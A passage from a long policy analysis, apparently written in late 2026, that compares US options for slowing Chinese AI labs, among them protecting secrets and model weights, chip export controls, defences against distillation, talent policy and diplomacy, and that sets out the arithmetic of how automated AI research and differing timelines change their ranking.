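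Chinchilla scaling took much longer to find. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting too much compute into larger models and too little into more data, and the correction came only in 2022. Byrnes suggests it took this long because the mistake mattered little until models became very large, and because finding it required many expensive training runs. Secrets like this are the most worth stealing, because a lab with few chips would have struggled to discover the error but could have applied the correction the day it heard about it.

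From so few cases, a reasonable guess is that it takes four to eight months to match an advance that outsiders can see, and one to two years to match a hidden one that takes large experiments to find. Suppose all American methods were hidden, would leak after three months, and would otherwise take a Chinese lab 18 months to rediscover. Perfect secrecy would then delay the lab by another 15 months, which is worth about four times the compute if methods improve threefold a year and 18 times if they improve tenfold. Aschenbrenner's lower figure is therefore possible only if hidden advances are typical and methods improve much faster than he assumed, and his upper figure looks too high even then.

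### Whether finding an insight takes many chips

How common the hidden advances are depends largely on how much compute research needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100 chips. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival countries. If so, even a lab short of chips quickly rediscovers what other labs keep secret, and secrecy gains them little.

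The method misses failed experiments that never reached a paper, and often the later work that showed an idea still worked in large models. It also leaves out everything the closed American labs have kept secret, which is the know-how in question. The number of operations used per innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to use around 1,000 H100s. That is more than the 760 or so that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule applies, although the large Chinese labs already have far more chips.

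In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2025) trained small language models at two scales, with and without various innovations. Some innovations, which the researchers call compute-independent, helped at both scales. Combining three of these gave the same performance with up to 3.5 times less compute. Other innovations, which they call compute-dependent, made the smaller models worse and gave the larger ones roughly no net benefit. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, is a typical compute-dependent innovation from their review of earlier work. It seemed to offer little when it first appeared in 2019, because models were then too small to run short of memory.

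Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, mostly through the Transformer and its derivatives. He concludes that export controls will slow China by making such advances harder to find and confirm. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though very few labs can afford the largest runs.

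Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a good reply about university groups and start-ups, but DeepSeek and Alibaba can easily run experiments of that size. The obvious example is DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on better chips for the comparable version of Llama. Josephson says the model's most important innovations were compute-dependent, but the controls left DeepSeek with enough chips to find and use them.

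The Chicago experiments also used models of at most 165 million parameters (the learned numbers in a model), thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and did not cover reinforcement learning. They support the idea that some insights need scale, but we can't tell from them where the threshold lies for the methods labs now keep secret.

### What a chip shortage does to a stolen secret

A lab needs data and engineers as well as chips to use a stolen training recipe, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, though a thief without them could sell the recipe to a lab that has them. Even for a capable lab, the value of a better method depends on how many chips it already owns. Doubling efficiency is worth another 100,000 chips to a lab with 100,000, but only another 10,000 to a lab with 10,000.

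Compute-dependent insights lose value in a second way, because they give a smaller multiplier to a lab with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 was 3,360-fold for a large training run and perhaps 20-fold for a run about a million times smaller. If that difference is spread evenly over the range, each tenfold cut in compute reduces the gain by a factor of about 2.3. That reduction applies to 11 years of progress, so a secret worth a few months would lose much less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping beyond the level that a lab's training compute can support.

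Evidence from finished models also suggests that clever methods seldom make up for a severe shortage of chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Training compute explained 80–90% of the best models' performance. Company-specific methods mattered more in smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. But the researchers count good datasets and teacher models among those methods.

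This is weaker evidence about two close rivals than it first appears. The compute behind the top models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period Mertens and colleagues studied, enough to outweigh any difference in method. The compute gap between leading American and Chinese labs is far smaller, so a twofold advantage in method could still matter a good deal.

A shortage of chips can also make theft more attractive, because a lab that can run fewer experiments takes longer to rediscover things. Suppose secrets leak after three months, and controls cut a Chinese lab from 100,000 chips to 25,000 and lengthen its rediscovery time from eight months to 12. Before the controls, theft saves the lab five months, which at the threefold rate is worth 58,000 extra chips. Afterwards, theft saves nine months and multiplies the lab's compute by 2.3 instead of 1.6, but because the lab has fewer chips to start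 with, that gain is worth only 32,000 extra chips. The controls therefore give the lab a stronger reason to steal, even though they nearly halve what the stolen know-how is worth in chips.

An American lab facing such a rival gains most by guarding results that took a great deal of compute to find but take very little to use. These include the rules for scaling up a training run and the record of which promising ideas failed when tried on a large model. A rival with few chips cannot easily repeat those experiments, and it learns nothing about them from using the finished product.

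## How time horizons and automated research change the ranking

The ranking of these policies depends on when a lead over China matters most, because some policies act within weeks but soon wear off, while others have no effect for years. For example, a secret that a Chinese lab would need 18 months to rediscover is worth a lot if the contest is decided in the next 18 months, but very little if it is decided in the 2030s. The ranking also depends on how far automated AI research, in which AI systems do a large part of the work of developing their successors, has progressed by then.

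### How quickly each policy acts

Blocking access to American models is the fastest measure. A lab can close a fraudulent account in a day and strengthen its safeguards within weeks, though a determined rival can open new accounts almost as quickly. Chip rules take months to have an effect. BIS's rule on rented chips came into force almost at once, but existing rentals can continue without a licence until mid-February 2027. A lab that loses its chips can still release the models it has already trained.

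The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time to take effect | What weakens it later |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking distillers' accounts | Weeks | New accounts, models with weaker safeguards |
| Restricting rented and smuggled chips | Three to 12 months | Evasion, Chinese chipmaking |
| Raising a lab from level 3 to level 5 security | A year at the very best | Independent discovery in China |
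| Hiring experienced researchers from abroad | Months, if visas allow | Automated research |
| Training new doctoral students | Five or six years | Automated research |
| Setting up an incident channel with Beijing | Months | A breakdown in relations |
| Agreeing on limits that inspectors can check | Years | Secret training runs |

Someone who thinks the next two years will be decisive should favour account blocks, enforcement of the chip rules, strict protection for a few unreleased models, and the incident channel. Among talent measures, only hiring and keeping experienced researchers would help in time. Over a ten-year horizon, green cards and doctoral programmes become much more attractive, and labs have time to build properly secure sites. Controls on chipmaking equipment also become more attractive, because they affect how many chips China can make in the 2030s.

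If the decisive models arrive in 2028, slow measures such as building a secure data centre may be finished too late even if they begin now. Someone who expects those models in 2036 has time to wait a year for better evidence.

### Stealing a model that can do research

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes what could happen if security falls behind. In it, China stays about six months behind a fictional American company, OpenBrain, until early 2027, when China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. Dean (2025) explains in *Security Forecast* why the forecasters thought the theft plausible.

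Dean expected American companies to have weak protection for their model weights through 2025, because about 1,000 employees at a leading lab needed to work with them. He expected the companies to reach security level 3 in 2026, mainly by restricting the fast internet connections out of their data centres. That part of the forecast has held up well, since outside estimates now put the leading labs at about level 3 for weights. In the forecast, however, the model is useful enough for AI research by early 2027 that Beijing makes a serious effort to steal it, and level 3 security cannot stop a state.

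In the scenario, the US government learns of the theft within a month and steps in. Even with top priority and help from very capable AI, getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months. Security specialists the forecasters polled at workshops mostly agreed that companies would need government help and more than six months to get there. RAND thinks some of the preparation takes years, which suggests that 12 months is optimistic.

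Secrets are even harder to protect than weights because they are much smaller. Dean counts a lab as secure if a thief cannot get even one of the ten most important kilobytes of its recent insights, and an employee can memorise a kilobyte. Stealing the weights means copying about two terabytes, which is about two billion times as much (Dean says a million).

Automated research could make insider leaks easier to prevent, because a lab that needs fewer researchers can give fewer people access to its secrets. Dean assumes that 0.5% of staff with access to the main secrets are leaking them, roughly the rate of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each person's chance is independent, a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains a spy. The probability falls to 63% for 200 people and 39% for 100. Dean expects a lab to cut access to about 100 people by the end of 2027,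 and to secure its secrets fully only in 2028.

In this forecast, the dangerous period starts when the model becomes worth stealing and ends when security is strong enough to protect it. That period may already have begun. Anthropic recently told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. The company's broadest security upgrade is not due until July 2027.

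### Whether AI is already speeding up research

Cotra's judgement relies on work by colleagues at METR, an independent evaluator, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of automated research at any lab. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

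The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of the conclusion.

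Outsiders would also struggle to see the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. That argument is hard to sustain given the internal models. The capability gap measured on public models could therefore stay at four to eight months while the real gap widened.

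Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said people were still involved even where AI was taking over parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

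On November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be a major factor without raising the overall pace of progress if improvements are also getting harder to find. The situation may have changed since October, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. The October report is better evidence of the pace up to then because it set out to assess that pace.

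OpenAI's results are mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen at Epoch AI used a new test called InnovationEval, and early results indicated that AI could not yet automate AI research.

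This is good evidence that AI greatly helps research at one leading lab, but weak evidence that the whole industry has sped up as much.

### What automation does to the value of chips, weights and people

To double the pace of overall progress, research has to speed up by much more than a factor of two. On the earlier assumptions, American effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from more chips and threefold from better methods. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale would mean 144-fold growth a year. If chips still contribute only fourfold, methods have to improve 36-fold, which is 3.3 times as fast on the same scale. Cotra gets a similar figure, 2.5 to 3.

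If research labour and the compute used for experiments matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling the speed with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what a stolen research model would be worth. Suppose AI makes an American lab's researchers ten times as productive, and a Chinese lab has equally good researchers but no such AI. If the Chinese lab stole the model, how much research labour it gained would depend on how many chips it could run the model on.

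| Chinese research speed, as a share of American | Equal chips | A quarter of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stolen model | 32% | 16% |
| With the stolen model | 100% | 25% |

The theft more than triples the lab's research speed with equal chips, but increases it by only a little over half with a quarter of the chips. These figures exaggerate the gain, because Chinese labs have useful AI systems of their own, but the pattern is plausible. Automated research makes weights more valuable to a thief, because a stolen model can help build its successor instead of just going out of date. It also makes chips more valuable, because AI systems running on them now do some of the research.

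An existing lead would grow as well. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind when the pace of American progress doubles, and its own pace stays the same. After a year, the Chinese lab would be where the Americans had been nine months earlier, and it would need another 18 months to reach the position they held by then. Theft would then save it far more time than it would today.

Automation will probably make recruiting human researchers more valuable before it makes it less valuable. While people still choose the experiments, an AI that makes each researcher ten times as productive also makes a good recruit more useful. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Recruitment would matter much less once a company preferred its AI researchers alone to the world's best human team without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines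 Update*, call an AI this capable a superhuman AI researcher.

Sceptics doubt that automation will go so far so soon. A lab with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for its experiments to run. Speeding up only one part of the job also has limited value. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and extra coding cannot substitute for the rest of the work, even instant coding can only double output. Thomas Kwa considers this kind of limit in a discussion of Anthropic's productivity figures. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants expected AI research to be fully automated and others saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools, with a range of views in between.

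If experiments limit the pace of automated research, a stolen research model is worth less and chips are worth more. If human judgement is the limit, recruitment keeps its value for longer. Chip controls therefore rank high on most views of automated research, at least while China cannot make enough chips of its own.

### Forecasts and the longer horizon

Lifland and colleagues, some of whom worked on AI 2027, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They moved their dates earlier mainly because of METR's study. Less than three months before, the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implies was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Their extrapolations gave results from February 2027 to mid-2028,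 but some start from METR's estimate and would be wrong if it were.

The labs' own dates are similar or slightly later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years.

Outside experts have given much later dates for a broad milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from experts and 2047 from forecasters with excellent track records.

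The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. AI could take over AI research well before it beats lawyers and accountants at everything. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's study. Lab leaders know more about unreleased models, but they also need to sell products and impress investors. These factors don't fully explain a 20-year gap. Averaging the forecasts would be a mistake, because it would give a date in the late 2030s that few of the forecasters expect.

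Short forecasts have also increased support for diplomacy. More than 1,350 employees of frontier labs have signed a statement on pacing AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. In the text, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduces, the signatories ask Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The people who most want these tools expect to have the least time to build them, and building them would take years.

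If the later forecasts are right, China would have years to build better chipmaking machines, train engineers and adapt its software to Huawei's chips. Suppose Huawei, which now makes about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, overcame its equipment problems in 2030, and its output then doubled every year relative to Nvidia's. It would catch up around the end of 2034. Chip controls would work throughout a two-year horizon but lose most of their force before the end of a ten-year one. In this example, each year that equipment controls delayed Huawei's breakthrough would keep chip controls useful for another year.

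## Turning beliefs and new observations into a policy mix

Washington has to divide its effort before anyone knows how much Chinese labs depend on American know-how. It can still work out which facts would change the right division, and by how much, if it converts each policy's effects into a common unit. The most convenient unit is months of know-how lag, because it can be used to measure the effects of both a leaked method and a shipment of chips.

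### An illustrative comparison of security and chip controls

This illustrative example uses round numbers. Suppose American discoveries leak to a Chinese lab after three months. If they didn't leak, the lab would rediscover them after 24 months with probability *p*, and after six months otherwise.

Today the know-how lag is three months whatever *p* is, because the leak comes before rediscovery. With perfect security, there would be no leaks, and the lag would be the time rediscovery takes, which averages 6 + 18*p* months. Perfect security would therefore lengthen the lag by an average of 3 + 18*p* months, which is three months if rediscovery is always quick, 12 if *p* is one half, and 21 if rediscovery is always slow.

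Suppose stricter chip controls take away half the lab's chips and so double the compute gap. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they take 12 × log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 7.6 months, to become twice as efficient. Losing half its chips therefore sets the lab back as far as using methods 7.6 months older. Security and chip controls are equally good when 3 + 18*p* = 7.6, which gives a *p* of about 0.25, and security adds more when *p* is higher.

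Neither policy is likely to work perfectly. Security might gain only half the expected months, for instance because a few leaks continue. Smuggling and rentals might offset part of the controls' effect, so that the gap grows only about 1.4-fold (the square root of two), which is worth 3.8 months. Strict security might also slow American research by 10%, a loss of 2.4 months over two years.

| Case | Security adds (months) | Chip controls add (months) | Break-even *p* |
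|---|---|---|---|
| Both work fully | 3 + 18*p* | 7.6 | 0.25 |
| Security delivers half its months | 1.5 + 9*p* | 7.6 | 0.67 |
| Evasion weakens the controls | 3 + 18*p* | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| Both problems | 1.5 + 9*p* | 3.8 | 0.25 |
| Full security, but research slows by 10% | 0.6 + 18*p* | 7.6 | 0.39 |
| Half security, and research slows by 10% | 9*p* − 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.94 |

Feasibility matters as much as beliefs about China. Someone who puts *p* at one half should prefer security if it works fully, because it adds 12 months while chip controls add 7.6. If security delivers only half of that, the same person should prefer chip controls, even with the same beliefs about Chinese labs. In the last row, security is harmful if *p* is below 0.1. Much of the argument between supporters of security and supporters of chip controls may be about which agency or company can do its job.

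By the same arithmetic, a talent policy whose recruits make American research 10% faster for two years gains 2.4 months, provided Chinese labs aren't collecting the results through leaks. Either of the other policies adds more when it works well, but this gain would exactly offset the delay from security rules that slow research by 10%. Strict security and easier visas are therefore more compatible than their supporters usually suggest.

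The comparison also depends on how fast methods improve. Doubling the compute gap is always worth one halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a given result falls by half. Epoch AI put this at about eight months for pre-training (roughly a threefold gain a year), with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The first row's break-even falls to 0.11 at five months and rises to 0.61 at 14 months. Other estimates are close to the middle of that range. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper on the falling cost of running models, also found roughly a threefold gain a year when it looked only at open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both figures with a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, which implies a halving time of six months and a break-even of 0.17.

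The faster estimates seem to favour security even more. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain for all stages of training, doubling the gap is worth only 3.6 months and the break-even is 0.03. The catch-up rate from MIRI, the institute where Scher works, implies a halving time of only two months, at which perfect security would win even if *p* were zero. But it describes labs that follow others quickly and cheaply, often by distillation. If that rate is right, six months is probably too long for the quick case and 24 months is rarely correct, so it would be a mistake to change only the halving time.

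The hardest input to estimate is *p*, roughly the share of valuable discoveries that are both hidden from outsiders and expensive to find.

### What the example leaves out

The example ignores distillation, in which a lab trains on an American model's answers and may match the model's abilities without learning the secret behind them. If distillation cut the longer rediscovery time from 24 months to 12, perfect security would add only 3 + 6*p* months, and the first row's break-even would rise to 0.76. A short time horizon has the same effect, because keeping a discovery secret for a second year adds nothing if whatever matters most happens within the first.

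Stolen weights are also missing. A low *p* is a reason to spend less on guarding methods, but not to leave weights unprotected, because a thief who takes a finished model doesn't need to rediscover the methods behind it.

The example also treats the two policies as independent, although a lab with fewer chips takes longer to rediscover things. If losing half its chips lengthened the quick case from six months to nine, perfect security would add 6 + 15*p* months instead of 3 + 18*p*. For low values of *p*, that makes security more useful once the controls are in place. The table also leaves out the cost of each added month. A policy that adds four months for the cost of 50 investigators may be better than one that adds eight but requires every lab to move into a guarded site.

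Supporters of diplomacy want to reduce the risk of a disaster, so its value can't be measured in months of lead. An official could ask how many months of lead the United States should give up for, say, a 1% lower chance of a war that began with a misattributed AI attack. Anyone who would give up even one month should want the incident channel to work, since making it work takes a small team and gives up no lead. An agreement to slow frontier research is much harder to judge, because the United States might lose many months of lead and nobody can say how much risk the agreement would remove.

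### The mix under four beliefs

The table divides additional staff, money and political attention, not what the government already spends. Account checks are part of lab security, but they have their own row because they need different people and cost much less. The percentages are judgements that take into account how feasible each policy looks at the end of 2026, and another reader could reasonably move any of them by ten points.

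| Share of extra effort | Chinese labs depend on secrets | They depend on distillation | They depend on American chips | Their progress is largely independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting secrets and weights | 45% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Account checks against distillation | 5% | 35% | 10% | 5% |
| Export controls | 30% | 30% | 55% | 25% |
| Talent policy | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Diplomacy | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

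If Chinese labs depend on secrets, most of the extra security effort should go to protecting a few long-lived insights, such as the rules for scaling up a training run. Fewer people should know them, and the government should help vet those who do. Export controls still get 30%, partly because security measures may be only half as effective as expected and partly because a stolen method is worth less to a lab with few chips. Talent policy should focus on keeping the people who know the most.

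If Chinese labs depend on distillation, defenses against it have to cover every leading American developer. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot changed its sources because OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to copy. Bringing the least protected company up to Anthropic's standard would probably achieve more than adding another engineer at Anthropic. Account checks can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, so a government that strongly believed Chinese labs depend on distillation would also have to ask American companies to consider carefully before publishing their best weights.

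If Chinese AI companies depend on American chips, more than half the extra effort should go to export controls, and much of that to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the controls of December 2024, and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's chip output, measured by computing power, could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would rise elevenfold, to about 11% of Nvidia's. Customs officers should therefore look for memory as carefully as for finished chips.

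This belief also makes large sales of Nvidia's H200 hard to defend. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so three million of them would have provided more than three times the computing power of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, but the licensing policy still allows the sales.

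If Chinese progress is largely independent, Chinese labs would stay about as close to American ones using their own methods and, in time, their own chips. Talent policy then gets the largest share of effort, because any gain in American speed adds fully to the lead when China isn't following American work. Export controls should shift from finished chips to chipmaking equipment, which determines how soon China can rely on its own chips. Lab security should concentrate on model weights. Diplomacy gets twice as much effort as under the other beliefs, because the United States can do less to delay the point at which both countries have dangerous systems.

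Beijing's aims may make that diplomacy a little easier. Chan (2026) told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI rather than achieve AGI. If so, Beijing would give up less than American companies would under a limit on the most extreme systems, and agreement might be harder to reach in Washington than in Beijing.

Most people will hold a mixture of these beliefs, and the simplest approach is to average the columns. Someone who thinks dependence on American chips and independent progress are equally likely would put 40% of extra effort into export controls, 20% into talent, 17.5% into protecting secrets and weights, 15% into diplomacy and 7.5% into account checks. Averaging works well for investigators, because an agency can hire them one at a time, but badly for measures that can't usefully be done in part, such as building a secure site or making a promise to Beijing.

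### Steps worth taking under all four beliefs

Some measures are cheap enough, or useful enough in every case, that they don't have to wait for the argument about Chinese progress to end. The following are worth taking under all four beliefs:

- Bring every leading lab up to level 3 security, including its contractors and outside testers, and protect the strongest unreleased models more strictly.
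- Let American labs share evidence about fraudulent accounts without fear of competition law.
- Find out who uses large clusters of American chips abroad.
- Hold back large sales of H200s, which Washington couldn't easily undo.
- Exempt AI researchers from the proposed H-1B fee and give them green cards quickly.
- Settle the operating rules of the incident channel with Beijing, and keep the AI Dialogue meeting.
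- Produce an official estimate of how much Chinese labs gain from each route.

Finding out who uses the chips is the least obvious choice of these for someone who thinks Chinese labs are independent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without checks on customers, the US government can't know how China uses its compute, even if it has no wish to interfere. The same information would show whether a new Chinese model came from Chinese chips, which is a large part of the case for independence. Chip use can be hard to trace. For example, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

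Talks also produce information. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials say that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials will learn something too, which is a reason to prepare carefully for the meetings rather than avoid them.

Of the items on the list, an official estimate might give the most benefit for the resources it uses. If a government used it to switch from the wrong column of the table to the correct one, 25% to 35% of the extra effort would be redirected. Producing the estimate would require classified intelligence and the labs' own records, which outsiders don't have.

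### Observations that should change the mix

The more likely a new observation is under one belief than under another, the more it should change the mix. For the person who was evenly divided between believing that China's progress depends on American chips and believing that it doesn't, an observation twice as likely under the first belief raises that belief's probability from one half to two thirds, and the share for export controls from 40% to 45%. An observation ten times as likely raises the probability to 91% and the share to about 52%. An ambiguous news report should therefore change the share by about five points, and strong evidence by ten or more.

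| Observation | Belief it supports | Shift it justifies | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 or Kimi K4 arrives months late, or with a wider gap | Distillation or American chips | About 5 points to account checks or chip enforcement, depending on the cause | Release dates, CAISI's tests, Epoch AI's index |
| Both arrive on time with no wider gap, and so do their successors | Independent progress | 5 points from export controls to talent and diplomacy for the first pair, 10 after the second | The same places |
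| Unpublished American methods regularly appear in China within about three months | Secrets | 5 points to lab security, 10 if the pattern continues | Chinese papers and code, set against American labs' dated records |
| Chinese labs find important techniques first | Independent progress | About 5 points to talent | Technical reports, and what American labs adopt |
| Proof that a Chinese lab trained a model with a stolen method | Secrets | 10 points or more to lab security | Indictments, trial evidence, intelligence findings |
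| Huawei's output on Chinese-made memory rises well above 1% of Nvidia's before 2029 | Independent progress | 5 to 10 points from policing chip sales to equipment controls, talent and diplomacy | Memory production, teardowns of new chips |
| Many more researchers leave American labs for China | Secrets or independent progress | About 5 points to talent, mainly for keeping people | Conference authors' career histories, lab staff lists |
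| A US–China agreement that each side can check | None of the four directly | 5 to 10 points to diplomacy | The published text, then the first results of checks |

Only proof that a lab stole methods clearly supports one belief, and even that proof matters less if the lab would soon have found the methods itself. A government can respond to the more ambiguous signals by shifting staff and attention, which it can later shift back. It should require much stronger evidence before doing something it can't reverse, such as selling a few hundred thousand advanced chips or driving away foreign researchers.

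### Separating the explanations for a late model

The next models from Z.ai and Moonshot will be the first useful test. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and later hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the chip rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' sources. Moonshot normally takes six months between major models and announced Kimi K3 in July, so K4 would be due around January. If Moonshot lost all its computing power abroad, K4 would slip to about the middle of 2027, and the longer interval alone would add three months to Moonshot's average lag.

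A delay to GLM-5.5 could have at least three causes. One is the model's size. It has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4, the stopgap Z.ai released in November, and training a model that much larger often goes wrong for reasons unrelated to American policy. Another is safeguards against distillation, which one of the sources blamed in part. The third is the chip rule, which took effect only on November 19. It can't explain much of the delay before then, but it could explain a slip into spring.

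Comparing the two labs would help separate these causes. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, while Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre with Chinese chips, as Constantin reports. In *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, a German account of the delays, Cornelißen (2026) adds that Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly decisive for Kimi K3. If chips are the main constraint, Moonshot should fall further behind schedule than Z.ai in 2027. If both fall behind about equally, the safeguards or ordinary engineering trouble become more likely explanations.

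If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 on schedule, that would be weak evidence that it can do without American help. Its existing compute rentals can continue without a licence until February 17, 2027, so it could finish most of K4's training on them. Moonshot is also trying to rent more capacity in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and can now distil Google's and Meta's models. The model after K4 would be a better test, especially if Google and Meta have strengthened their safeguards by then. Interpreting that test would require knowing where Moonshot trained the model and which other models' answers it used. American labs' account records and licence applications to BIS could supply some of this information.

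GLM-5.4 may provide evidence sooner. Z.ai says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters. If CAISI found the same on its own unpublished tasks, that would be good evidence of independent ability, although Z.ai could still have trained GLM-5.4 on saved answers from American models.

Prices can show whether the chip rule is working before any model does. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 by late November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times. If rental prices abroad keep falling while black-market prices in China rise, the rule is probably keeping Chinese customers out. If both fall, supply may have grown, or Chinese customers may have found a way around the rule.

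A small change in the measured gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence that the real gap has changed. On Epoch AI's index, the American record rose from 146.8 points in April 2025 to 154.0 in November, or about a point a month. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scored 144.6, with an uncertainty range from 141 to 147. That six-point range corresponds to about six months of American progress, so a single release that seems to widen the gap by two months could easily be noise. Three or four Chinese releases in a row with a wider gap would be much stronger evidence.

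### Leaked methods and Chinese inventions

If an unpublished American method turns up in China after three months, it may have leaked, or a Chinese team may have had the same idea. Speed alone doesn't show which happened, but comparing methods that outsiders can infer from a finished model with those they can't would help. A lab without inside information should match the first kind fairly soon and take much longer to match the second. If a Chinese lab matches both equally fast, leaks are the more likely explanation.

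Only the American labs can supply the dates for such a comparison. CAISI could ask each lab, in confidence, for a list of 20 important methods and the month it found each one, then watch for those methods in Chinese papers and code. If 12 of the 20 had not appeared after 18 months, leaks and quick rediscovery would both look less common than many people fear, unless Chinese labs were using the methods without publishing them. With open Chinese models, such unpublished use is easier to check for when a method changes a model's design than when it changes how the model is trained.

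Arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than ideas are, because two teams could easily invent the same training method but would be unlikely to choose the same pointless number. Mapmakers used to draw a street that didn't exist so that they could recognise copies of their maps. A lab could similarly put an odd but harmless setting into its internal documents.

Chinese inventions are ambiguous for the opposite reason. DeepSeek-V3 used a form of attention that needs less memory, changes to how the model sends each word to specialised parts of itself, and training that predicts several words at once. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* treats these as examples of the usual pattern, in which new techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. DeepSeek published its techniques, but a closed American lab may already have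 had something similar. The clearest sign of a Chinese lead would be American labs changing their training after reading a Chinese paper. CAISI could ask the labs' staff about that too, since they would know if it had happened.

### Huawei, departures and agreements

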